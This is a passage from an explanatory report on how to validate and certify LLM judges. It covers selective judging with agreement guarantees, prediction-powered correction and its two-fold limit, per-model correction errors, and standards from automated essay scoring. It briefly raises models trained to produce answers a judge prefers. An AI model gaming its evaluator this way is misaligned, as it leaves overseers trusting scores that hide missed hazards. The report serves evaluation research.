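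P(judge agrees with the human label, given that it issues a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the permitted disagreement rate. The guarantee can fail if the labelled sample happens to be unrepresentative, and the user also chooses the probability of this (10% in these experiments). When Jung and colleagues set a 90% agreement target for comparisons of summaries and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random data splits, the system met the target in 90.8% of them.

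Higher targets leave more work for people. The first two columns come from the summary experiment in *Trust or Escalate*, and the third applies those rates to 10,000 comparisons.

| Target agreement | Share the system judges | Comparisons left for people, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.9% | 2,210 |
| 85% | 67.6% | 3,240 |
| 90% | 55.7% | 4,430 |
| 95% | 28.9% | 7,110 |

The system seems to decline the items that people disagree on more. On a set of chatbot comparisons, an average of 82% of raters chose the majority answer on the items it declined, compared with 90% on the items it judged. Sending the declined items to people would therefore have them review many of the disputed ones.

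The meaning of the guarantee depends on whose label counts as "the human label". For the summaries, it was the majority vote, so a judge that always sided with the majority would meet any target while contradicting the same minority every time. For the chatbot comparisons, it was one person's choice. That is harder to match than a majority label, so a judge held to that standard has to decline more often.

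The guarantee is also an average over all the items that the system judges. If four fifths of the replies are in English, a 90% agreement rate could combine 94% on those with 74% on replies in other languages. The system could also meet the guarantee and still miss hazards. If it judged 5,570 of 10,000 replies and disagreed with people on 10% of them, it would make 557 errors, which could easily include all 50 hazardous replies. And if the judge and the raters overlook the same hazard, the judge will be confident and its label will match theirs, so nobody will check the reply again.

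New items also have to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting the threshold on some models' answers, then judging answers from other models. The system still met its target more than 90% of the time. They didn't test models trained to produce answers the judge prefers, which would be a much harder case.

### Correcting the judge's average

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that letting a judge decline to score some items can distort a comparison between models if it declines more often on a good model's answers than on a bad one's. A developer who needs only each model's average score can instead keep all the judge's verdicts and correct the average.

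Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies. People then label another 200 replies chosen at random, and they pass 74% of these while the judge passes 82%. The judge is too lenient by eight points on this sample, so the corrected pass rate is:

0.80 + (0.74 − 0.82) = 0.72

This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right answer on average whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the human labels are right. The remaining question is how many human labels it saves. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can stretch a random sample of human labels by more than this factor:

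1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the share of items the evaluated model gets right. The factor is then at most two, so even millions of judge verdicts can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

An invented example shows why high agreement doesn't help much. A model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. One judge passes every answer, and another fails all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Both agree with the truth 90% of the time. The first judge doesn't help estimate the model's score, so the developer needs as many human labels as before. For the second, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so about 556 human labels with the judge are as useful as 1,000 without it. The saving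 is no larger because the model is so accurate that half of the answers this judge fails are right.

When Dorner and colleagues tested real judges on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts raised it slightly above two in one more case. Savings can be larger when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises to four. The judges in these tests are old, but the proof applies to any judge, including crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

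Without correction, a judge with a good agreement score can still make large errors. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Its ranking of two models is therefore certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points, and guaranteeing the order of two models that are two points apart would take agreement above 99%.

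Reusing one set of human labels for several models would save money, but it can make the errors worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies a correction that makes this tempting:

corrected score = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of right answers the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

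Suppose a judge passes 90% of the right answers from each of two models. It also passes 40% of model A's wrong answers and 60% of model B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. If A is right 55% of the time and B 50%, the judge passes 67.5% of A's answers and 75% of B's. If the developer measures the judge's errors only on A's answers, J is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the corrected scores are 55% for A and 70% for B. The correction doubles B's false lead from 7.5 points to 15.

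Fiedler found a similar reversal with real models on biology questions. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In one comparison, using a shared correction led to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and how much it differs between them, which requires human labels for answers from every model.

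Correcting for one known bias, such as a preference for long answers, takes less work but can backfire. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), removing a judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the summaries that human raters scored highest, because those raters also gave longer summaries higher scores. The experiment can't show whether the raters were right to do so.

Even with a perfectly corrected average, a developer can't tell which verdicts are wrong. They might know that 2% of replies are harmful without knowing which ones to block.

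### What essay scoring learned earlier

Testing companies faced many of these questions before language models became judges, because they wanted software to mark essays in place of people. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed guidelines for high-stakes exams. At the testing organisation ETS, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three limits from that work that are in wide use:

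- The weighted kappa or correlation between the software's scores and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- The software's kappa with a person should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two people.
- The software's average score should differ from the human average by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The second limit compares the software with one person, and people with each other, which avoids the pooling problem in many papers on AI judges. The third detects software that is too generous or too strict, which a correlation would not show.

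Williamson and colleagues also count the consequences for subgroups of test takers as essential evidence. An overall average can hide these consequences. If software marked a tenth of students half a standard deviation too low and everyone else slightly too high, the errors could average to zero.

Later work at ETS showed that the usual limits can conflict with other evidence. Casabianca and colleagues discuss a measure called PRMSE, which compares the software's scores with the average that an essay would get from all possible raters:

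PRMSE = 1 − (software's mean squared error / variance of the essays' true averages)

A PRMSE of 1 means the scores are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than giving every essay the same average mark. Unlike kappa, PRMSE isn't lowered by inconsistent raters. Casabianca and colleagues report one exam question on which the software had a kappa of 0.86 and almost the same average score as the human raters, but a PRMSE of 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a kappa that high implies a PRMSE above 0.4 if human and software errors are unrelated. The two figures may come from different sets of essays, or the 0.25 may be a poor estimate. Either way, a developer who checked only the usual limits would have had no reason to investigate.

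Estimating PRMSE requires two or more human scores for some of the essays. In the main dataset that Casabianca and colleagues used, 568 of 11,532 test takers had them. This takes less human scoring than rater equivalence, but PRMSE still uses the average human score as the truth, so software gets a better result if it reproduces a bias that most markers share.

### What a certification report would contain

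A report that certifies an AI judge should start from the decision the judge will make, such as ranking models or screening replies.

| What the report should give | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| The judge's intended use, and the cost of a missed hazard and of a false alarm | A decision by the developer before testing |
| Who the raters were, their instructions, and each rating with an anonymous rater ID | The original ratings, kept unpooled |
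| Which answers raters would accept | Response sets, or both formats on about 100 items |
| How closely the judge predicts the division of opinion | Squared distance between distributions |
| How many people the judge is worth | Rater equivalence, with the method of combining labels |
| Whether the judge fails particular groups of raters | Group-wise replacement tests |
| Results at each level of disagreement | Separate scores alongside Human-Ceiling Agreement |
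| How many items the judge declines, and its agreement on the rest | Selective judging, with the human reference named |
| Average scores with margins of error, and J for each model | Correction with human labels for every model |
| Missed hazards and false alarms | Items with independently confirmed answers |
| How the judge performs on outputs optimised to please it | Answers from models trained against the judge |

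Few developers would need every row. A team that ranks models on exam questions could skip response sets, and a team that never uses the judge in training could skip the last row.

Two hundred replies with ten ratings each, or 2,000 ratings, would be enough for a first estimate for most of the rows about disagreement. Hazards need their own sample, because a random sample would contain too few. If a judge catches all 50 hazards in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6% (at 95% confidence). To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the judge would have to catch every one of about 300 confirmed hazards of the kind it will face.
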